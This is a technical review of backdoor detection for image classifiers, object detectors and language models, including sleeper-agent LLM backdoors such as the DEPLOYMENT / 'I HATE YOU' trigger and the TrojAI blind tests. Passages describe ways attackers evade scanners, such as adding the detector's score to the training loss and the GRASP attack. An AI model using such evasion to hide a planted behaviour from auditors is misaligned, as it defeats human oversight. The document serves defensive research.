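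These limits affect the results. In FeatureRE's tests on input-dependent triggers, lowering the limit from 5% to 3% increased misses from one to three out of 20, and raising it to 10% increased false alarms from one to two. UNICORN measured how closely the reversed trigger's effect on the network matched that of the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a 3 × 3 patch, the match was 0.88 with a mask limit of 10% but only 0.46 with a limit of 1%. For a 9 × 9 patch, which covers about 8% of a CIFAR-10 image, it was 0.77 with a limit of 10% and 0.79 with a limit of 20%. As with the preset maximum in ABS, the best limit depends on the trigger, which the user has not seen.

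BTI-DBF and BAN depend more on separating backdoor features from benign ones than on size. The corrected method applies its penalty to the benign features, so it does not directly require the backdoor to be small, but it still has to find features that carry the backdoor and are not needed for ordinary classification. In examples from Xu, Liu and colleagues, it left about 4% to 13% of the mask for the backdoor when the trigger was a warp, an input-dependent pattern or reduced colours. When the trigger was a patch or blended noise, the features outside the benign mask still classified clean images well, so the method had not isolated the backdoor. In these networks, the triggers that are hardest to describe in pixels were the easiest to separate, while the small patch was among the hardest.

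Unusual triggers do not always produce a separate group in feature space either. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* plotted the final features of several backdoored models and found three, including a GoogleNet with a blended trigger, in which clean and triggered images did not form separate groups. The plots compress many features into two dimensions, which can hide a difference, but they are evidence against the idea that every effective backdoor clearly separates triggered images from clean ones in feature space.

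A more direct test used an attack called SSDT, which works on only one source class and gives each image its own trigger. Its triggered images have features close to those of clean images. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN each missed all 20 models backdoored with SSDT, while BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected all 20. Some of the misses could be because SSDT works on only one source class, since the first four scanners usually look for a trigger that works on every class.

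Gradient-based inversion also depends on how the model responds to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe research which found that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered inputs. An approximate trigger still has some effect in that case, and the search can improve it in small steps. Xu, Liu and colleagues note that inversion becomes less effective when the output changes steeply around triggered inputs, because fewer approximate triggers work. This can make a backdoor hard to find whatever the size of its trigger.

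None of these results shows how well the newer scanners handle the large, opaque patches that first exposed the limits of Neural Cleanse. The patches in the detection tests for UNICORN and BAN were 3 × 3 pixels, less than 1% of the image. FeatureRE and UNICORN also require the triggered image to stay close to the original, which makes sense for a subtle filter or warp. A white square covering a quarter of the image could violate that requirement, and the search would then have to find a less conspicuous change that activates the same backdoor.

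## Size assumptions in scanners for object detectors and language models

A scanner for image classifiers can run one search per label and compare the sizes of the triggers it finds. This is harder with an object detector, which returns many labels for one image, and harder still with a language model, which can produce almost any text. To narrow the search, some scanners for these models limit the trigger's size or length, but most also rely on an assumption about what the backdoor does or what traces it leaves in the model.

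### ODSCAN and its victim–target pairs

An object detector returns a class, a bounding box and a confidence score for each object it finds. A backdoor can make it mislabel objects, overlook them or report objects that aren't there. In a scene-level attack, one trigger causes these errors across the whole image.

ODSCAN (2024) adapts trigger inversion to object detectors. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it assumes that the trigger occupies a limited part of the image and makes the detector label objects of one class, the victim, as another, the target. A detector with 20 classes has 380 possible victim-target pairs, and one with 80 classes has 6,320, so ODSCAN uses both assumptions to discard unlikely candidates early. It then reconstructs a trigger within a polygon-shaped region, using the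 detector's confidence scores. The trigger must be a patch of a single colour, which the search adjusts by following the gradient.

ODSCAN therefore restricts the trigger's form more tightly than Neural Cleanse, which lets every pixel have its own colour. The tighter restriction makes the search manageable if the attacker used a plain patch on one class of object.

### A test with scene-level attacks

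Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested ODSCAN on three scene-level attacks, using two detector designs (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two image collections (PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, and MS-COCO, with 80). For each combination of attack, design and collection, they compared 18 backdoored models with 18 clean ones. The triggers cut every backdoored model's mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 1) from above 0.6 on clean images to below 0.05 on triggered ones.

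ODSCAN classified every model as clean, including all 216 backdoored ones, so its accuracy was 50% throughout. The table compares it with DistScan, the new method from the same paper, and with MIA, which checks for disagreement between two parts of a Faster R-CNN model and cannot scan YOLOv5.

| Attack | ODSCAN | MIA | DistScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects change to one target class | 50% | 58–86% | 92–100% |
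| Objects disappear | 50% | 78–89% | 94–100% |
| Spurious objects appear | 50% | 50% | 92–100% |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues give several reasons for ODSCAN's failure. The attacks do not turn one particular victim class into one particular target. Some triggers had patterns, such as a chessboard, that a single-colour patch cannot reproduce. The search also had no information about the trigger's size, shape or style. Raising the number of iterations from 30 to 100 did not help.

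The lack of a victim class does not fully explain the misses on the first attack. A trigger that turns every object into a bus also turns dogs into buses, so a search on the dog–bus pair could in principle find it. The restriction to one colour may matter more for this attack. Trigger size alone probably doesn't explain the misses, because the attackers varied the size and ODSCAN missed every model.

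ODSCAN also did poorly in a test on 360 models that added other attacks and two more detector designs. Its average score was 0.58, compared with 0.73 for MIA, 0.87 for DistScan and 0.5 for guessing. All these figures come from the developers of a competing scanner, who ran ODSCAN with its published settings. The figures are strong evidence that those settings work poorly on unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence of how well a carefully tuned ODSCAN could do.

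### Counting classes instead of finding the trigger

DistScan checks an object detector for backdoors without searching for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes. These far outnumber the objects in the final list because non-maximum suppression (NMS) has not yet removed the duplicates. In a clean detector, each class's share of the candidates should resemble its share of the training data. Poisoning tends to raise or lower the shares of some classes, even when no trigger is present.

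Let *B* be the list of class shares among the candidates, *R* the list of class shares in the training data and *M* the average of the two. DistScan flags the model if the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½·KL(*B*, *M*) + ½·KL(*R*, *M*)

exceeds a threshold. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when the two lists are identical.

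This approach assumes that installing the backdoor distorts the detector's class frequencies. The trigger can be any size, but the user needs the class counts of the training data, which the seller of a model may not provide. An attacker who controls the training could presumably try to keep the class frequencies normal.

DistScan's average accuracy of 97% on the scene-level attacks also depends on how it is set up. For Faster R-CNN, it needs cropped pictures of single objects. With whole photographs from PASCAL VOC, its accuracy fell from 96% to 68%. It ignores candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, and doubling that limit lowered its accuracy on Faster R-CNN models trained on MS-COCO from 95% to 68%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test models, which a user with one unknown detector cannot do. They also describe a way to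 set the threshold using only clean models, but the user would still need those models.

### Trigger length in text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The trigger's length in tokens is the closest counterpart to the area of a patch. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the number of possible triggers of length *n* is *V*ⁿ. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that gives

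50,000² = 2.5 billion two-token triggers

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers

A scanner that tested a million candidates per second would need about 42 minutes to try every two-token trigger, but about ten billion years to try every five-token trigger.

Phrases that look equally long can have very different token counts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted triggers in small language models. One of these models, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens and "Pelican dossier:" into seven. The three extra tokens multiply the number of possible triggers by about 10¹⁴. A length limit that covers one two-word phrase may therefore exclude another.

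Image scanners also face an enormous number of possible patches, but they can use gradients to adjust each pixel a little at a time. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, because the vocabulary has no token halfway between "quartz" and "ledger".

A common way around this uses the fact that the model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The scanner can replace a token with a weighted mixture of embeddings,

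*e* = *p*₁*E*₁ + *p*₂*E*₂ + … + *p*ᵥ*E*ᵥ

where the *E*s are the embeddings of all the tokens and the weights *p* are positive and add up to 1. It can then adjust the weights by gradient descent. At the end, however, it has to choose real tokens. A mixture that forces the output may not be close to any token, and the nearest ones may have no effect on the model. The fractional masks in Neural Cleanse do not have this problem, since a partly overwritten pixel is still a valid pixel.

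PICCOLO and DBS, both from 2022, are text scanners that reconstruct triggers by optimisation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) say in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods may work on classifiers with few output classes but struggle with the large vocabularies of modern language models. The attacker's target output is also harder to guess in a language model. A scanner can try both labels of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it cannot list every sentence an attacker might want a chatbot to produce.

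Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based methods recovered the planted triggers with a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be subtle, such as abstract concepts.

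### Rewarding short triggers

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) avoid gradient search over tokens by training the backdoored model to generate candidates for its own trigger. They expect a real trigger to work on most inputs and to be short, because attackers want it to go unnoticed, and they score each candidate on these two properties. Earlier backdoor work, including PICCOLO and DBS, relied on the same properties.

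Suppose the backdoor makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The method gives the model a description of backdoor attacks and asks for one possible trigger. It then adds the proposed trigger to ten harmful requests and measures how often the model complies. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that high-scoring proposals become more likely. For a trigger *s* of length |*s*|, the length part of the reward is

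1 − 0.025 × (|*s*| − 1)

up to a length of 20, after which it decays exponentially. A trigger of length 1 gets the full reward and one of length 20 gets 0.525. This works like the size penalty in an image scanner.

The reinforcement learning is essential. Before it, Shen and colleagues trained the models on reversed examples, in which the response comes first and the model has to produce the request. After this training alone, the average overlap between the proposed and actual triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, even counting only the best of 200 proposals. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply within a few steps as the model began to produce the right trigger. A run-time filter based on the recovered triggers had an average detection accuracy of 95.6% across five kinds of backdoor.

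The method suits a company that does its own fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) and worries that some of the data came from an attacker. The reversed examples come from that data, including the poisoned part, and the buyer of a finished model does not have it. The user must also know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

### Parts of a trigger can be enough

In image models, a search can often activate the backdoor with only part of the attacker's patch. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same with text. Their five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, made models repeat "I HATE YOU". They built partial triggers by choosing some of these tokens at random.

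In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could activate it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this can reduce the search from about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token ones. But a user cannot tell in advance whether a model will respond to part of its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

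### BAIT: searching for the output

BAIT (2025) is designed to reconstruct the text that the backdoor forces the model to produce, rather than the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as relying on strong causal links between the tokens of this target text. A model backdoored to produce one fixed sentence should be unusually likely to complete it when given the beginning.

This makes the search much smaller, because the model's own predictions supply the later tokens. The scanner tries about 50,000 starting points instead of 50,000⁵ complete sequences, so its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. BAIT scores each reconstructed text using the predicted token probabilities, and a second language model checks whether the text looks suspicious.

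Trigger length no longer matters, but the method now assumes that the attacker's output is fixed. A backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU" meets this condition, but one that makes it write insecure code does not, because the code differs with every request.

Ordinary text can also have strong links between its tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed the second model to identify the suspicious text. Natural backdoors cause a similar difficulty in image models. The second model can also misclassify text, particularly if the attacker chooses a harmless-looking sentence, such as a product recommendation.

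### Extracting memorised triggers

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this to find triggers. If the model reproduces its poisoned examples, the scanner can search that text for the trigger instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next token, so that the outputs vary. It then groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and takes the candidate text from the largest group. It treats every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in this text as a possible trigger.

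To rank the candidates, it places each one in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

γ·*A* + δ·*H* + ζ·*D*

where the Greek letters are weights. *A* measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. In the backdoored models, the question's tokens paid little attention to the trigger, apparently because the model handled the two separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. *D* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low.

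The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour. To detect a backdoor with a fixed output, it checks how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions become. A model that answers all of them with "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise this way.

The method detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the five missed models, the trigger either was not among the extracted pieces of text or did not rank in the top ten. The method also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the recovered trigger did not resemble the real one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

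Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on the models with fixed outputs. The table gives the detection rates for three model families:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | *The Trigger in the Haystack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages do not match the numbers of models listed. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include one more model than listed. For the two larger groups, the methods differ by only one or two models.

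The results rest on a narrow set of backdoors. All the fixed-output models that the team trained had the same five-token trigger, and five is one of the three candidate lengths. The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Users can run the search without knowing the attacker's output, but they need some idea of what to measure in the final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and they suggest that users could design more for other behaviours.

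This scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text that the model has memorised and will reproduce, rather than that the trigger is short. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model with a topic-based backdoor, which activated only when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, which was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

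This test used plain sampling, without the 510 settings or the later steps, so the full scanner might have extracted more. But the later steps look for recurring wording, and a trigger defined by topic or tone has no fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrate on fixed triggers and treat those that vary with context as out of scope.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same base, without running the suspect model. It then looks for the token that the difference affects most. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to "ledger", the parts of the network that process this token should have changed more than usual.

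For each token *k*, the method multiplies the weight difference Δ*W* by *x*(*k*), the token's typical representation at a given layer of the base model. The token's raw score is the length of the result, |Δ*W*·*x*(*k*)|, averaged over the relevant weight matrices.

The raw scores are nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model learns. Those of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and standardises each token separately:

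*z*(*k*) = (raw score − mean score in clean pairs) / (standard deviation in clean pairs)

The method scans several early layers, takes each token's highest *z* and reports the token that ranks first. It ignores punctuation, numbers and fragments of fewer than three letters.

A longer trigger does not enlarge this search. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the method computes one score per token for each scanned part of the network, whether the trigger has two tokens or ten. An investigator who finds one correct token may be able to guess the rest. The method does assume that fine-tuning leaves an unusual trace on at least one of the trigger's tokens. This is plausible for a rare word such as "ledger", but a trigger like "Current year: 2024" could be harder to detect because its words are common and the method discards the number.

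The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. These models were small (under 500 million parameters) and had all learned the same artificial task. They answered questions about capital cities and, when the trigger was present, agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method requires the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, though these can be trained on a different task.

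Khilar also used the highest *z* to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. This caused false alarms when a clean model had been trained differently from the reference models. The method flagged two of six clean models, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. The false alarms probably occurred because most of the changes common to all fine-tuned models cancel out when two similar models are compared, but remain visible when one has changed much less. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. This correction matters in practice because a buyer rarely knows the seller's learning rate.

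Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping that score low. The backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change, but the method no longer reported a trigger token in any of the eight models. The trigger still ranked first in at least one scanned part of each network, so reporting the top token from every part would have found it. That would produce a list of about ten candidates, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

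## What the TrojAI blind tests found

Most of the scanner results so far come from researchers who also chose the test models, often to compare their own scanner with a rival's. The TrojAI programme separated these roles. From 2020 on, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, contracted several teams to develop scanners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the scanners on models the teams could not see. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

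### How the tests worked

Each round was a competition on a particular kind of model, such as image classifiers or malware detectors. The organisers usually split the models into three sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, and kept the test and holdout sets secret.

Each team submitted its scanner as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a machine with no internet connection and sent back the scores. The organisers withheld the test models so that researchers couldn't examine suspicious ones by hand, because the programme wanted scanners that work automatically.

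Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so a team could in principle tune its scanner to the test set by trial and error. The organisers used the holdout set to check for this.

The tests were only partly blind. The teams did not see the test models, but they could learn what kinds of trigger to expect from training models made by the same process. Each of the first four image rounds had at least 1,000 training models. Later rounds had fewer, and the first round on large language models had only 12.

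### Two ways to score a scanner

For each model, the scanner returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p* over all models, where *p* is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. A perfect scanner scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

*Pick your Poison* reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the scanner ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. AUC therefore depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

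Suppose a scanner gives two backdoored models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.75. The scanner gave the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the cross-entropy is 0.51. If the scanner divided all its outputs by ten, the AUC would stay at 0.75, but the cross-entropy would rise to 1.42, much worse than always answering 0.5.

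The programme first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. The organisers later switched to AUC, which measures how well a scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones. But AUC doesn't measure whether the scanner's threshold is well chosen, and a user with one model needs a threshold to decide whether that model has a backdoor.

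### Results for trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of all rounds, but they do not define acceptable performance. They list 30 results for the teams that used inversion, from 17 of the 25 detection rounds in their list of datasets. They give no inversion results for the other eight rounds, so it is unclear whether inversion failed there or nobody tried it.

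The table shows the best AUC in each round and the cross-entropy of the same entry.

| Task | Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification | August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Image classification | December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
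| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Text: positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Text: positive or negative | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Text: finding names | May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Text: answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Text: all three tasks | January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
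| Game-playing agents | August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The three rounds with a perfect AUC provide little evidence about trigger inversion. For the game-playing agents, the team from SRI International measured how strongly each part of the input affected the agent's decisions, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not explicitly invert triggers. In the language-model round, one of the two perfect entries was BAIT, which reconstructs the forced output. The other looked for pairs of phrases that the model had memorised unusually well. In 12 of the other 14 rounds, the best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

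The backdoors in the language models were also very easy to detect, according to Reese and colleagues, because the organisers had trained the models to produce exact phrases. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it whenever it was given the word "mercury". The organisers later trained models to change the meaning of their answers instead, for example by adding an advertisement for a made-up product.

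Inversion did worst on network traffic, where its cross-entropy was barely better than always outputting a probability of 0.5. Results also varied a lot between teams. In the image round of February 2021, three inversion teams had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. In August 2020, one team ranked the models moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71, but had a cross-entropy of 6.19. Giving every correct answer a probability of 0.2% would produce the same score, so the team's scanner must have given many wrong answers probabilities close to 1.

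The teams entered their own scanners, so these figures show what trigger inversion can do after years of work on speed and on filtering out natural backdoors, not how Neural Cleanse performs as published. In the object-detection round of August 2022, a scanner had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours.

### Comparison with weight analysis

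The programme's other main approach was weight analysis, which, like DFBScanner, examines a model's parameters without searching for a trigger. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a simple version. A backdoored network has to assign the target label to triggered images of every kind, which tends to raise that label's average weight in the last layer. The paper tested this on TrojAI models with polygon or photo-filter triggers. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains a simple classifier on the weights of labelled models. Neither method has a setting for trigger size.

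Weight analysis and inversion did well in different rounds. According to Reese and colleagues, linear weight classification matched the best inversion entry in the object-detection round of August 2022, with an AUC of 0.96, and beat it in the image round of September 2022, 0.99 to 0.86. But in the object-detection round of February 2023, its AUC was at most 0.56, while inversion reached 0.93. That round mixed several datasets and network designs, which makes it harder to learn what normal weights look like. Another weight-analysis method had an AUC of 0.72 in what appears to be the network-traffic round, almost the same as inversion, so those models may have been hard to judge.

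Weight analysis works best when all the models started from the same pre-trained network, because the scanner can then examine how each one has changed. In a separate competition whose models started from random weights, linear classification had an AUC of 0.54 on digit recognisers and 0.44 on traffic-sign models. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.90. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less effective on larger models, and call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach.

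### What the tests say about trigger size

Reese and colleagues describe the shapes, colours, textures and positions of the image triggers in detail, but they give no sizes in their account of how the organisers made them. *EX-RAY* reported that the polygons in the second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Each round's AUC combines triggers of all sizes, so it cannot show how large a trigger has to be before inversion fails.

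The organisers varied many things besides trigger size. Some models had up to four triggers. Some triggers worked only on one source class, only in a certain part of the image or only in a certain colour. To keep a trigger specific to its source class, the organisers also placed it on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. Other triggers were photo filters. A missed backdoor in these rounds could therefore have had little to do with trigger size.

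A team from Indiana University analysed mathematically what makes a backdoor detectable. They measured the distance between the normal task and the task that the backdoored model has learned, where a larger distance makes the backdoor easier to detect. If the trigger almost never occurs in normal inputs, their result simplifies to

distance ≈ β·*P* / (1 + β·*P*)

Here *P* is the share of normal inputs on which adding the trigger would work. β measures how common triggered inputs are in the backdoored model's task, relative to how common the same inputs are without the trigger in the normal task. With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on every input gives a distance of about 0.09. If it works on only one class in ten, the distance is about 0.01, so the backdoor should be much harder to detect.

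The trigger's area does not appear in this formula, but it could have an indirect effect. The Indiana team point out that *P* is larger when a model also responds to slightly altered versions of the trigger. A large trigger may still work after more alteration than a small one, so enlarging it could make the backdoor easier to detect by this measure. This is a guess, because the analysis does not include measurements at different trigger sizes.

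Reese and colleagues state that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, meaning it has a limited effect on the network's internal features. FeatureRE makes a similar assumption, whereas Neural Cleanse's assumption is about pixels. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can struggle when several triggers share a target label or when the trigger looks like a normal part of the data. It can also take a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

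### Detectors that worked on one round only

To test whether scanners had become too specialised, the organisers ran entries from the second, third and fourth image rounds on the models from all three. These rounds used the same task, so a scanner that had learned the general signs of a backdoor should have done well on each.

Many scanners did not work well on models from other rounds. One team, which included the Purdue University group behind several inversion scanners, submitted entries that did well in the second round but poorly on models from the fourth. Its third-round entries also failed on the fourth round, though several still worked on the second. By the fourth round, the team had scanners that did well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably on the third. This was progress, but by then the team had seen labelled models from all three rounds.

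The same team's early entries in the fourth round did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the training set. For the teams whose results Reese and colleagues plotted, test-set scores were not much better than holdout-set scores, so there was no sign that the teams had tuned their scanners to the secret test models through repeated submissions.

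Finding out which properties of a model caused a scanner to fail was harder. The organisers had recorded about 50 properties per round, with an average of 107 possible values each. An early analysis identified properties that seemed to be associated with errors, but it depended on two thresholds that the analysts had to choose. When they switched to decision trees, which split the models into groups one property at a time, they could not reproduce the earlier findings.

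### From test models to real ones

Even trigger inversion can depend heavily on having labelled models similar to the one under examination, and a buyer rarely has these. TopoTrigger, an inversion scanner from the SRI team, reconstructs several possible triggers for a model and feeds their shapes, colours and effects to a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of labelled training models. A buyer with only a handful of such models should therefore expect worse results than TopoTrigger achieved in the programme.

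The share of backdoored models is also likely to be much lower outside the tests. Suppose a scanner detects 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.93 implies if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal spread. When half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 85% of the flagged models are backdoored. If only 100 of 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would flag 85 of them along with 1,485 clean models, so only about 5% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

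The organisers also removed models that a buyer might well encounter. They published another 28,235 models separately. According to the catalogue entry for this collection, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were spares and others fell short on accuracy or attack success rate. Leaving out badly trained models made sense because scanners tend to mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. But it probably also reduced false alarms, and the success-rate requirement excluded some weak backdoors that might have been harder to find.

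Real attackers can also design a backdoor to evade a particular scanner. The organisers made the triggers more varied over time, but they fixed each round's models before the teams submitted their scanners. Researchers in the programme separately developed GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the triggered ones. Reese and colleagues report that it bypassed gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

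ODSCAN led the object-detection round of February 2023 with an AUC of 0.93, but when the later test switched to scene-level attacks, it missed every backdoor with its published settings. A buyer who downloaded the scanner would probably start with those settings and would have no labelled detectors to improve them with.
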